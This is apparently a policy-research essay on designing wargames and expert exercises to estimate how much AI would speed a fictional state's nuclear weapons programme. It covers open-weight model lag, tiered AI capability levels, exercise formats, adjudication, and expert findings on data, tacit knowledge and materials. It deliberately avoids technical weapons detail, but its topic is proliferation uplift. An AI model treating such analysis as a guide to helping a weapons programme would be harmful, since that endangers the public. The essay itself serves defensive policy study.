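The evidence on how far downloadable models trail hosted ones is much better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time between a downloadable model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best downloadable model, and 93 days had passed since a closed model reached its level. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

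Other estimates of the lag are broadly similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. However, the lag depends on which models are compared. In the comments on *How far behind are open models*, readers placed one Chinese model five months behind some closed models and eight or nine behind others they considered equivalent.

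An exercise can reasonably assume a lag of three to six months in general ability. The lag could be longer in a specialised field such as nuclear engineering, and developers may have stronger unreleased models.

Suppose organisers wrote their briefing in December 2025 and ran the exercise a year later. They chose the best hosted model at the time of writing as their "advanced model" and assumed that the isolated state could not get it. With downloadable models four months behind hosted ones, the state could have downloaded an equivalent by April 2026. By December it could have downloaded a model as good as the best hosted models of August. The "advanced model" would therefore be worse than the free model in the baseline, and the comparison would be meaningless.

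The US restriction of June 2026, which was meant to keep Claude Fable 5 and other models from foreigners, had a similar outcome. Within five months of the order, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. The first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, so Fable 5 must have scored lower.

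Mozilla estimates that the length of task AI models can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At those rates, it grows in a year by a factor of about 4.5 for closed models and more than 8 for open ones. These trends may not continue, and handling longer tasks on a benchmark does not translate directly into a faster weapons programme. But a year-old description of what AI can do is probably badly wrong, so organisers should check theirs again shortly before the event.

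### One scenario, three levels of AI

A more durable solution is to describe the AI by what it can do and run the scenario at several levels of ability, keeping the state, its goals and its starting point the same. Weapons experts can then judge how a given level of AI would affect the programme without having to guess how good AI will be in 2030, which even AI specialists have a poor record of predicting.

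For the isolated state, the briefing might describe three levels:

> At Level 1, the downloadable assistant, staff run a freely available model, trained only on public information, on the state's own computers. It saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, but makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. At Level 2, the specialist colleague, the model is as useful as a knowledgeable specialist in every relevant scientific and engineering field, and can work on an analysis for weeks with little supervision. It has no effective safeguards, and staff have given it all the programme's own records. At Level 3, the automated research team, AI can do nearly all the desk work of a large, first-rate research team, including planning and checking its own results. It comes with the same records as at Level 2, but no extra equipment, nuclear material,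 factories or robots.

Level 1 is close to what a state could have in December 2026. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 roughly this rating. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, and Raschka rates Kimi K3.1 Pro as equal to Fable 5.1 in general ability. Nobody has shown publicly that Kimi would do equally well on nuclear questions, so even Level 1 assumes that it would. Level 2's standard of expertise comes from the next step on Anthropic's scale, and Level 3 is adapted from Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Without the last sentence of Level 3, participants may treat automated research as if it could build a plant.

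In the earlier example, the isolated state needed 84 months with downloadable models and 78 with the advanced one. If those are the estimates for Levels 1 and 2, and the experts estimate 75 months for Level 3, then something other than research is limiting the programme's speed, and the ministry need not worry much about which AI forecast is right. If they instead estimate 50 months for Level 3, when AI will reach that level becomes one of the most important things for the ministry to find out, and it should ask AI researchers rather than weapons experts.

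Levels 1 and 2 differ in both the model and the data, so the six-month difference between their estimates could come from either. If there is time for a fourth run, the organisers can repeat Level 2 without the programme's records. The difference between the two Level 2 estimates is the time the experts think the records save.

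## Choosing the form of the exercise, the players and the rules

The ministry now has a precise question, a fictional state and three levels of AI, but it still has to decide what the participants will do. They could talk through the scenario together, play against one another in teams, argue about the effect of each move, or play a short game many times with one thing changed.

### What each form can answer

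A seminar-style tabletop exercise suits a ministry that does not yet know which factors matter. In this format, the facilitator often decides what happens next, according to OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, background reading for a 2020 wargaming course in Canberra.

CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes a series of this kind, on how new surveillance and warning technologies might affect a nuclear crisis. Nearly 150 people took part in eight runs. The runs showed how much participants' existing anxiety about escalation could complicate a crisis, which the researchers had not fully anticipated. CSIS did not design the series to produce replicable numbers. One of its two scenarios had a near-equal opponent early in a crisis, and the other had a much weaker opponent after fighting had begun, so if players behaved differently in the two, nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

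A refereed wargame with opposing teams is better when the answer depends on how people react to each other. For instance, the isolated state might use AI to get by with fewer new staff, and a neighbour might take the reduced hiring as a sign that the programme had stalled.

Such games take a lot of work. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the US Naval War College. In one large game he described, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and a schedule of two moves a day leaves about two hours for adjudication. A proliferation game needs far fewer orders, but its referees would have much less experience to draw on for each one.

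In a matrix game, a player describes an action, the result it should have and the reasons it would work, and others give reasons why it might not. An umpire weighs the arguments and sets the odds, and a dice roll often decides the outcome. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a US research organisation, told the same forum that this style suits small groups, and topics so new that nobody knows what to put in a model. He also likes that everyone hears the debate. These features fit AI and weapons programmes well, but a confident speaker can get better odds than the argument deserves. Organisers should record the odds as well as the dice result. If the umpire gives a move a 70% chance and it fails, the failure is very weak evidence about AI.

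In an experimental wargame, researchers run a game with simple rules many times and change one thing between playthroughs. With dozens or hundreds of playthroughs, they can begin to tell whether a difference in outcomes came from that change or from chance. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) recommends this method for studying AI in nuclear decisions, comparing players who have an AI adviser with players who don't. It contrasts the method with Proud Prophet, a 1983 US game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped to change policy.

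This works well for questions about people's choices, such as whether leaders become bolder when they have AI. It works much less well for the ministry's main question. If the designers write a rule that AI shortens a stage by 20%, playing the game 200 times does not test whether that figure is right. Suitable players are also scarce, because few people know much about weapons programmes and most of those who do are busy.

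The ministry should probably begin with a tabletop exercise to find out what the experts disagree about, then build a small matrix game or refereed wargame around those disagreements. An experimental game makes sense once there is one specific choice to study.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

The best-documented series comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and began with nuclear proliferation. In *"The Day After..." Study*, conducted for the US Air Force, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) put 239 people through one or more of four scenarios. Teams of six to twelve acted as advisers to the US president. They started on the day of some critical change, such as the Soviet Union losing central control of its arsenal, then moved to the day after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Finally they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered what policies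 might have prevented the crisis. At each step they wrote the president a memo.

Millot and his co-authors explain why they rejected other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. Percentages from a survey might have suggested more precision than the researchers could claim. They also considered a game between two opposing teams, but individual games might have gone too differently to compare. They claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but did not claim that their results were statistically meaningful.

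The backward step would work well in an exercise on acquisition. The ministry could open with the isolated state announcing its first bomb, then go back six years and ask what had made the bomb possible and whether AI had contributed. Starting from a success could make success look likely, so a second group could start from a programme that had collapsed.

RAND now uses the format for crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, and play senior US officials 12 to 18 months in the future. They face a crisis in one turn and a new development, which usually makes it worse, in the next. Note-takers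 record which judgements the discussion depends on and what the players wish they had. Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved, writes that the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

The closest published exercise to one on AI and nuclear acquisition is RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, which concerns biological weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of it with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular actors. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance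 and early warning.

However, the scenario assumed that AI had produced the virus, so the exercise could not test whether AI made a difference, which is what the ministry wants to know. The ten runs are evidence about how officials might respond to AI-enabled weapons, not about how much AI helps anyone to acquire them. The biological scenario also doesn't fit nuclear programmes well. Producing fissile material usually takes years, so a nuclear version of the race in the scenario would be much slower. Health surveillance detects an outbreak after it has begun, whereas nuclear inspectors hope to find a programme before there is a weapon.

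The disagreement over whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer does apply to the ministry's exercise. Participants who heard the same scenario still differed about how much AI mattered, and their policies followed from those views. The ministry should ask each participant to write down how much they think AI matters before anyone speaks, and again at the end.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar finding from six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI between China and an American company. How forcefully participants wanted to respond depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. This is another reason to define the AI in the briefing.

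In 2026 RAND used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 15 to 20 senior officials in each country acted as a cabinet dealing with criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints appeared, and the cabinet's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

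The ministry could borrow this twist almost unchanged. In the first turn, the isolated state could use a powerful model only through a foreign company that might cut it off. In the second, an equivalent model would become free to download. If the programme team then did not change its plans, relying on the foreign company had probably not been holding it back.

The two-hour format is a poor fit for the rest of the ministry's question. Senior officials can attend a game that short, but players need more time to think about a programme that lasts years. The US Navy's "360" games are slower and run by email. Will Startin, who designs them, told the Naval War College forum that players get two weeks to prepare a move and the referees get two weeks to rule on it. With that much time, historians and engineers could consult their own files before answering, provided that the email system was secure.

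### Four worlds in one day

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, brought more than 60 officials, technical experts and others to Washington. They discussed AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders to nuclear forces. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* contains the materials.

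The organisers began with two uncertainties, which were how far states would build AI into these systems and how strong the international rules would be. They combined these into four possible worlds, called the AI Stability Zone, AI Arms Race, Human Controlled Stability and Asymmetric Instability. Groups listed the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for a world to come about, then discussed its risks and opportunities.

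The conclusions about command systems do not apply to a state building its first weapon, but the grid of two uncertainties is useful. The ministry could replace those uncertainties with how capable the state's AI is and how much access inspectors have, to test whether AI matters more when inspections are weak. It should vary only those two things between worlds. The Washington worlds also differed in their recent crises and in which states behaved recklessly, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of AI.

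The organisers asked participants not to "fight the scenario". This is reasonable when time is short, but in an exercise on acquisition, an expert who objects that AI could not do something is giving the ministry the information it needs. Participants should accept the description of the AI but be free to dispute any of its supposed consequences.

### Who needs to be in the room

Four of the 239 people in the 1993 study came from the Department of Energy and its laboratories, and 32 came from the Air Force's headquarters staff. That mix was defensible for a study of how Washington should respond once other countries had the bomb, but an exercise on how a state gets the bomb needs a different mix of people.

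Organisers easily forget to invite historians of weapons programmes, who know how often programmes have stalled because agencies fought each other or a leader lost interest. Without them, physicists and AI researchers may treat a weapons programme as one long research project and credit AI with saving months that it would still lose to cabinet disputes.

AI researchers are included to explain what the model in the briefing could and couldn't do. Without them, the other players rely on their own experience with chatbots. The European officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves and had to depend on its developer's account. But a group of AI researchers tends to assume that a problem solved on a computer is nearly solved in a factory.

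A secret programme moves more slowly than an open one, because it has to hide its spending, hiring and building. People who have worked in safeguards or intelligence know what foreigners would notice and what precautions a careful government would take. Without them, players will tend to run the programme as though nobody were watching. The timetable will then be too short both with and without AI, and the exercise will miss any help AI gives with secrecy.

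An exercise about a fictional state still needs regional experts, who understand how governments of that type behave. A leadership that distrusts its own scientists, for example, might forbid them to use a foreign AI model, or have somebody read every question they put to it. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) warn in *Wargame Pathologies*, a catalogue of the ways wargames fail, that people playing an opponent may assume it thinks as they do, or may follow its supposed doctrine too rigidly.

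Weuve and colleagues also note that players in unfamiliar roles drift towards the level of decision-making they know. A nuclear engineer who plays the president may spend the whole turn on engineering. Organisers can help by having former officials draft realistic options for the president.

Each field should have at least two participants, so that no single AI researcher becomes the only authority on AI. If there are several groups, each should have a similar mix. Smith and colleagues published the make-up of their four groups, which varied a lot. One group consisted of 11 current or former officials. Another had 12 people, nine of them junior analysts and none of them current or former senior decision-makers. If these two groups had reached different conclusions, the difference in their experience might well have been the reason.

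Players often behave differently in front of officials from their own agency, so the organisers of most professional military games promise not to attribute remarks to individuals. A former inspector, for example, may not want to be on record explaining what inspectors tend to miss. The ministry's staff should not be the referees if the ministry already favours restricting AI exports.

### Classified and hazardous information

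Much of the information that would settle disagreements during an exercise is classified. Some unclassified information is also dangerous. Experts can sometimes combine public facts into an information hazard, which is true information that could help somebody do harm. Security clearances and rules against discussing classified documents do not solve this problem.

The simplest protection is to keep the exercise general. Participants use broad names for the stages, and their moves concern money, staff, time and diplomacy. An expert can say that a stage would take about two years, and that AI might save two months, without explaining how to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise used hypothetical scenarios to avoid classification limits.

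Organisers should also appoint someone with the right background to stop a discussion that becomes too specific. That person should check the notes before anyone else sees them, because remarks that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Nobody should record the exercise, paste the notes into a hosted AI model for a summary, or settle an argument by asking a real model about weapons.

A government can go further by using a separate panel of cleared experts. According to Pellegrino, the Naval War College sometimes divides its adjudicators this way when a game involves different levels of classification. The ministry's panel could estimate how long a stage would take with and without the AI, and pass only the range to the open game.

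When a secret panel makes the rulings, players cannot see the reasons for them. Weuve and colleagues write that when people don't understand a model, players may refuse to believe it, while the people running the game may believe it too readily. A secret panel could cause either result. It can reduce the problem a little by saying how confident it is and whether its members disagreed, without revealing its technical reasons.

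### Who decides what the AI achieves

Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that common ways of ruling on moves become unreliable when the problem is new and there is little experience or data. He thinks one cause is that organisers treat the adjudicators as impartial when they are the dominant players. Another is that organisers make the players' decisions the main output of the game.

In the ministry's exercise, the date of the first bomb comes largely from the referees' rulings. The organisers should therefore treat the referees as experts whose judgements they are collecting, and question them as closely as they question the players. Pellegrino told the forum that if you concentrate on the rulings instead of the players' decisions, you've "got your eye on the wrong ball". That seems right for a game about how leaders behave in a crisis, but not for this exercise.

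Pellegrino also points out that a referee who relies on expertise is still following rules, though they are unwritten and come from one person's experience. People can object to written rules before play begins, but written rules can also acquire more authority than they deserve. For example, a designer might make up a figure for how much AI helps with planning, just to keep the game moving, and months later a reader might find it presented in the report as a finding.

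Slides from the British site Professional Wargaming list other methods, including panels, voting and "Senior Officer Present". The ministry should avoid the last, because a senior officer may know little about what AI can do. Voting isn't much better if most of the voters know nothing about the point being decided. If the members of a small panel write down their estimates separately before they talk, the ministry can at least see how far they disagree.

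### One turn in the isolated state

Suppose the ministry runs a refereed wargame with four teams. One team directs the isolated state's weapons programme, and the other three play the inspectors, a neighbouring state and a major power that enforces sanctions. Each turn covers six months, and the current turn falls in the programme's second year.

The turn begins with a briefing in which every team receives the same page of public news and a private page of its own. The programme team learns that one of its projects is five months late. The managers blame a shortage of analysts, but a building contractor is also behind schedule. The team has a fixed budget and the Level 2 AI, the "specialist colleague" from the earlier briefing.

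The team then writes its move in private. It will give the AI most of the routine planning and reporting across the programme, transfer 30 analysts from that work to the late project, and spend part of its budget on training them. It will also offer to hold talks with the neighbour on border trade, to keep relations calm. The players must also state on the form what they expect to gain and what they would have done without the advanced AI. They expect to recover all five months, and without the AI they would have left the analysts where they were.

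Two referees now separately estimate how much time the project recovers. One thinks the shortage of analysts was the main problem and estimates four months. The other blames the contractor and estimates two. They still disagree after discussing it, so the chief referee takes the midpoint, following a rule set before the game. The project recovers three months and is now two months late. The bomb may still not be finished any sooner if another stage takes even longer.

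Each team gets only the information it could plausibly have, so no foreign team finds out that AI was involved. The programme team hears from its managers that the project has "largely caught up". The neighbour receives the offer of talks and hears a rumour that some government analysts have changed jobs. The major power hears about the talks and has to decide whether to object. The inspectors get no new information because nothing has changed at the sites they visit.

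Before the next turn, a note-taker records the move, both estimates, the referees' reasons and what each team learned. The referees also write down what fact would have changed their minds. The referee who allowed four months says proof that the contractor was causing the delay would have done so, which gives the ministry something specific to ask people who have managed such projects. Recording all this promptly is important because 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears if nobody captures it immediately, according to Downes-Martin, whom Weuve and colleagues cite.

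### The same turn without the advanced AI

From the record so far, AI appears to have saved three months. To check this, the ministry gives a second group the same briefing but limits its programme team to the Level 1 AI, the downloadable assistant that the state could have had anyway.

The second team can't hand over as much of the planning work. But it notices that many of the programme's reports have few readers, so it cancels them and moves 20 analysts to the late project. The referees rule that this saves two months, which means the advanced AI was worth about one month in this turn, rather than the three months in the first ruling. Those three months included the benefit of moving staff, and the state could have had most of that benefit without the advanced AI.

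The first team had said it would have left the analysts where they were. The team may have been sincere, but people are poor judges of what they would do in other circumstances. Sepinsky thinks players' inability to predict their own future decisions limits the accuracy of wargames more than any flaw in the models does. Asking players to imagine the game without AI therefore can't replace having them play it that way.

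Written rules can decide the answer in advance. Suppose advanced AI cuts the time for every research task by 30% under the rules, and the programme has 50 months of research to do, one task after another. The research will finish 15 months early whatever the players do. If repeated pairs of runs, with and without AI, always differ by exactly 15 months, the organisers can tell that they are measuring their own rule.

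Something similar may have happened in a Cold War game. The political scientist Reid Pauly told the Naval War College forum that senior American players had usually been reluctant to use nuclear weapons in the archived games he studied. In one of the few exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency plan but never got the chance to order it. An audience member suspected that the strike came from the way the game worked, and said the organisers should have asked the team whether it wanted to go ahead.

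Paired runs are hard to compare because the groups contain different people and their games soon diverge. By the third turn, a neighbouring state may have signed a trade deal in one game and be preparing for war in the other. The organisers can script the foreign teams' moves, or return both groups to the same position at the start of each turn. They can also have every group play both versions. Because people do better the second time, half the groups would start with the advanced AI version. Even then there will be few pairs, which limits how far the results generalise.

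Smith and colleagues may do something close to a paired run by repeating their scenario with players who can quickly trace the source of a cyberattack, to see how much that would help. Between their first four runs, they made small changes to the scenario to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible when exploring a new subject, but in a paired run even a small improvement to the briefing would spoil the comparison.

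If the ministry cannot afford a second game, it can at least test the referees. It gives another panel the same move from the programme team, except that 30 experienced planners from a friendly country do the work instead of the AI. The briefing says the planners would do the same work at the same speed, with the same mistakes. If this panel allows two months where the first allowed three, the difference may come only from using different referees. If several panels show the same gap, the referees are probably giving AI extra credit because it is AI.

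## The parameters experts identify

Nobody appears to have published a wargame or tabletop exercise devoted to whether AI would help a state acquire nuclear weapons, so the ministry probably can't save work by copying one. Governments may have run one in secret.

Most of the published games closest to this question begin with states that already have nuclear weapons. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, describes a wargame in which Russia moves into a Baltic state while North Korea provokes a crisis with South Korea. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), language models lead two fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is also about crisis decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes proliferation scenarios, but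 its subject is how language models tend to behave in them. Shenk and colleagues describe a RAND game about acquiring biological rather than nuclear weapons.

Research on the wider subject is also at an early stage. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew on five expert workshops to produce a list of research that still needs doing.

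The best available substitute for a game is a pair of studies, both mentioned earlier, that asked experts directly.

### How the two studies worked

The larger study, by Bajema and Zarka, covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for it. The Vienna Center published the report on 29 January 2026, but it is dated September 2025, so its evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

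The researchers wrote a survey based on a literature review and preliminary interviews. They then held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed the survey's findings and used forecasting techniques to imagine what might happen in the near future. The researchers describe no opposing teams or moves, so this was expert elicitation followed by a discussion, not a wargame.

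The survey divided a weapons programme into five stages (research and development, acquiring materials and equipment, production, weaponisation and delivery) and asked how AI might affect each. Bajema and Zarka sought out people who advise or support government decision-makers. They considered much of the existing literature speculative, and there are few historical cases to learn from.

The survey had about 150 questions, some on an agree-or-disagree scale and some open-ended. Respondents saw the sections that matched their expertise and could skip questions. Most core nuclear questions got 20 to 42 answers, the biological ones 29 to 53, and the chemical ones 17 to 34. Respondents' backgrounds included nuclear engineering, non-proliferation and AI, and most came from the United States and allied countries.

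The published report contains none of the ratings. It uses phrases like "most respondents agreed" without giving how many agreed or how strongly. It also doesn't state how many people were interviewed or attended the workshop.

This limits what the ministry can do with the results. On a question with 20 answers, "most" could mean 11 people against nine, and the majority would flip if two people changed their minds. Because some people skipped questions, two results may also differ only because different people answered. An expert who expects AI to save a week on a task and one who expects it to save two years would both tick "agree" when asked whether AI can help. The ministry can therefore learn from the survey which factors experts consider important and roughly which way AI pushes each of them, but not how many months AI would save.

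In 32 interviews published in November 2025, NTI asked six questions, mostly about what makes the use of nuclear weapons more or less likely. Proliferation still came up often enough that NTI made it, together with nuclear terrorism, one of the three main groups of risks. NTI looked at AI in combination with other commercial technologies and chose not to focus on whether AI would help low-capability actors acquire nuclear weapons. It attributes views to "several" or "multiple" interviewees without giving numbers.

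These two studies yield seven parameters: access to relevant data, tacit knowledge, materials and industrial capacity, advanced manufacturing, staff and organisation, visibility, and the state's starting point.

### Access to relevant data

Bajema and Zarka built their analysis around data. AI learns from examples, so it can learn little about a process that nobody has recorded in machine-readable form. They distinguish between predictive AI, which is trained on carefully selected and often private data to do one specialised task, and generative AI, such as chatbots, which learns mostly from the internet.

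Most of the nuclear respondents agreed that predictive AI could help with design work if it had good data. They saw generative AI as a modest aid, and less useful for specialised or classified work. The point about predictive AI is among the firmest nuclear findings, but it depends heavily on good data, which a state trying to build its first weapon is unlikely to have.

AI therefore makes a state's existing data more valuable, which favours experienced states. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a February 2026 roundtable similarly expected AI to automate parts of nuclear weapons research, particularly where a lot of data had accumulated. They considered this less risky than using AI to support launch decisions. That makes sense for a country with an arsenal, but in a country without one, the risk would come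 from the research.

Theft could change this. Bajema and Zarka warn that as nuclear-armed states digitise their classified records, hackers using AI will have more opportunities to steal them. They do not estimate how likely that is. The ministry has already had to decide whether the isolated state can steal a model, and it should also decide whether that state can steal data, which may be worth more.

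### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, such as a baker's ability to tell by feel that dough needs more water.

The Vienna study's experts seem surest about tacit knowledge. Most nuclear respondents stressed that gaps in practical and technical knowledge limit what AI can do. Bajema and Zarka write that AI can record what experts know and suggest what to try when something goes wrong, but it can't supply dexterity or the judgement that comes from repeated failure. They conclude that AI may reduce the need for human expertise without eliminating it, and that it helps people who are already skilled the most. It may also add to the tacit knowledge a programme needs, because teams have to learn how to work with it.

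Some of NTI's interviewees were less sure that tacit knowledge would remain a barrier. They thought AI could make it more accessible and could speed up research by identifying dead ends.

Part of this disagreement may arise because people use "tacit knowledge" both for know-how that nobody has written down and for skill that nobody could write down. AI could plausibly help an organisation collect and pass on unwritten know-how, but it can't do much about physical skill until robots have it. The ministry could ask its experts how much of what the isolated state's staff lack could be written down. Nobody has published an estimate, and the answer could matter more than the choice of AI model.

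AI might also make the problem worse. NTI notes that people who hand over routine work to AI can lose the skill to do it themselves. A new weapons programme has to train its first generation of specialists, and juniors usually learn by doing routine work. If AI does that work for them, the programme might save time early on but lose some of it later, when nobody has the experience to notice the AI's mistakes.

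### Materials and industrial capacity

Of the parameters, the experts expect AI to change fissile material production the least. Bajema and Zarka write that AI cannot produce fissile material or replace the facilities and resources that production requires. Survey respondents thought AI might help production run better, but that poor data and the complexity of the process would limit the benefit. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

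The technology for producing fissile material has already become cheaper and less conspicuous without help from AI, and a small weapons programme needs much less production capacity than a civil power industry. Some of NTI's interviewees therefore feared that AI could help a state find ways to produce material on a small scale that outsiders would struggle to notice.

Respondents in Vienna's survey were mostly thinking about AI improving existing kinds of plant, while some of NTI's interviewees had a new kind in mind. The survey respondents' view seems the better guide for the next few years. A state would still have to build any new kind of plant and get it to work reliably, and Levite and Dalton's account of past programmes suggests that this is the hard part. But if the interviewees' fear came true, it would remove the obstacle that makes most other savings irrelevant. The ministry could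 include this scenario as an unlikely variation, run separately so that it does not affect the main estimate.

This parameter also includes supply. Bajema and Zarka think AI might help a state obtain goods covertly, and they recommend that governments update export controls to account for this. Some goods get past sanctions even without AI. One of NTI's interviewees observed that Russia had obtained microchips and other parts despite sanctions, but lacked the people to compete in new technologies over the long run. The ministry's briefing should state which goods sanctions keep out of the isolated state, because participants who assume a perfect blockade will underestimate what the state can do both with and without AI.

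### Links with advanced manufacturing

Bajema and Zarka describe 3D printing and robotics as possible bridges between the information AI works with and the physical objects weapons programmes need, because both technologies turn digital instructions into objects or actions.

The survey respondents expected these technologies to bring incremental advantages, mainly in making ordinary components and improving general efficiency, but were sceptical about the most specialised and sensitive parts. The study's list of trends, drawn from expert discussions, includes stronger claims. It suggests that combining AI with these technologies could shorten timelines, shrink production sites, help a programme avoid detection and help compensate for a lack of tacit knowledge.

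The difference may arise because the researchers asked survey respondents to assess claims about what AI could do, but asked discussion participants to look for patterns and the forces that might drive future change. People who look for ways something could happen usually find some. The experts agree that AI makes advanced manufacturing more useful to a weapons programme, but they don't seem to have settled how large the effect is. An exercise could help by asking the same people both questions and having them explain any gap between their answers.

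### Staff and organisation

AI could reduce the number of people a programme needs. Bajema and Zarka include lower personnel costs among the economic forces that encourage the use of AI in nuclear work. But a programme that builds its own AI system needs AI specialists as well as nuclear engineers, and the two groups rarely work in the same teams or institutions. Bajema and Zarka also list bureaucratic inertia and poor coordination as things that could slow or derail such a project.

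Even in the United States, policymakers often don't understand what current models can do and AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations, according to participants in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable. The isolated state might find it even harder to combine the two kinds of expertise, since a secret programme deliberately keeps its teams apart. An engineer may not know what the next building is for, and so couldn't tell an AI specialist what data to look for there.

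Managers might also decide not to use AI. Bajema and Zarka point out that scientists solved many of the technical problems of weapons programmes decades ago, so a state may do better with methods that already work. Some of the experts they interviewed complained that risk analysts expect too much novelty from hostile actors, most of whom stick with what they know.

This argument is stronger for an expensive in-house system than for an assistant that staff can download for free. A cautious director might keep AI out of important technical decisions but let it write the monthly reports. In the ministry's wargame, the programme team should at least be free not to use the AI, since that may be a common outcome.

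AI therefore has opposing effects on this parameter. The study doesn't report how many experts expected the savings in staff to outweigh the difficulties, or whether the survey included that question.

### Visibility

Fewer staff and smaller sites would make a programme harder to notice. Bajema and Zarka report that AI could reduce a capable state's risk of detection, especially when combined with robotics or 3D printing. NTI goes further and says its interviews suggest that technology undermines confidence that anyone would find a secret programme.

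However, NTI's report also contains much of the evidence for the opposite view. People and objects now leave a trail of data wherever they go, which NTI calls "digital exhaust", and AI can find patterns in it that no analyst would see. After a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023, the Russian government said the soldiers had given away their position by using mobile phones. NTI raises digital exhaust mainly as a danger to existing nuclear forces, but it could also expose a secret weapons programme, because the scientists and their families have phones too.

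Allison and Herzog describe the result as an arms race between hiding and finding. The experts are fairly sure that AI will affect visibility, but they have not established whether it will help hiding or finding more, which depends partly on how other states respond.

### The state's starting point

One of the study's firmest findings, which applies to all three types of weapon, is that capable states gain most from AI. Bajema and Zarka's respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser".

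The experts said less about the level of capability at which a state benefits most from AI. For biological and chemical weapons, the study concludes that AI gives the greatest advantage to mid-level actors, who have relevant scientific training but don't know how to make weapons. It does not say this about nuclear weapons, but its findings would be consistent with the same pattern. A state with competent engineers and an unfinished programme is able to use AI and still has problems that AI could help with.

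If that is right, the isolated state could gain more than the newcomer, and perhaps more than its poverty would suggest. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to be of limited use to states without access to classified information. The ministry's extra Level 2 run, without the programme's records, would test how much such access matters.

### Efficiency more than access

Bajema and Zarka sum up AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They argue that AI can make parts of a programme faster or cheaper for a state that could have built nuclear weapons anyway, but does not enable other states to build them. They therefore answer the question in their title by concluding that AI has so far brought evolution, not revolution.

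The main argument for this conclusion is that a state has to complete every stage. AI is strongest at modelling, searching and analysis, which come early and are done on computers. A state that does these very well still has to produce the material and assemble a working weapon. Bajema and Zarka add that promising designs often fail when built, which computing cannot fully prevent.

But a large enough gain in efficiency can become a gain in access. Suppose the isolated state's programme needs 200 specialists and the state has only 120. If AI reduces the number needed by 30%, the programme needs 140 people and still can't go ahead. If AI reduces it by 45%, the programme needs 110 and becomes possible. The experts might describe both reductions as improvements in efficiency.

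The same applies to secrecy. A state may be able to build a weapon except that its neighbours would notice and stop it. If AI made the programme small enough to hide, the state would gain access to a weapon without learning anything new.

These examples only apply if the state is short of something AI can replace. If the isolated state had 200 specialists but no means of producing fissile material, it still couldn't build a bomb, even if AI reduced the staff it needed by 45%. The conclusion about access therefore depends mostly on whether the experts are right that materials remain the main barrier and that AI can't do much about it. The ministry should ask each expert how much faster the work would go with AI, what would stop the state from finishing at all, and whether AI would remove that obstacle.

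### What has changed since the survey

The respondents gave their answers at least 15 months ago. At the rates Mozilla estimates, the length of the tasks that AI models can handle has since grown more than sixfold for closed models and about fourteenfold for open ones. Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly. They also worried that nuclear experts, used to a slow-moving field, might become complacent about AI, which could apply to some of their own respondents.

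The respondents' description of public AI models has aged the most. They expected states with fewer resources to depend on public models that often give plausible wrong answers only an expert would catch. Models still make such mistakes, but the biology experts who tested Anthropic's model in September mostly found it a real help, and a model of similar general ability is now free to download. The isolated state's scientists can probably get considerably more help with knowledge than the respondents expected, although nobody has published an equivalent test in nuclear engineering.

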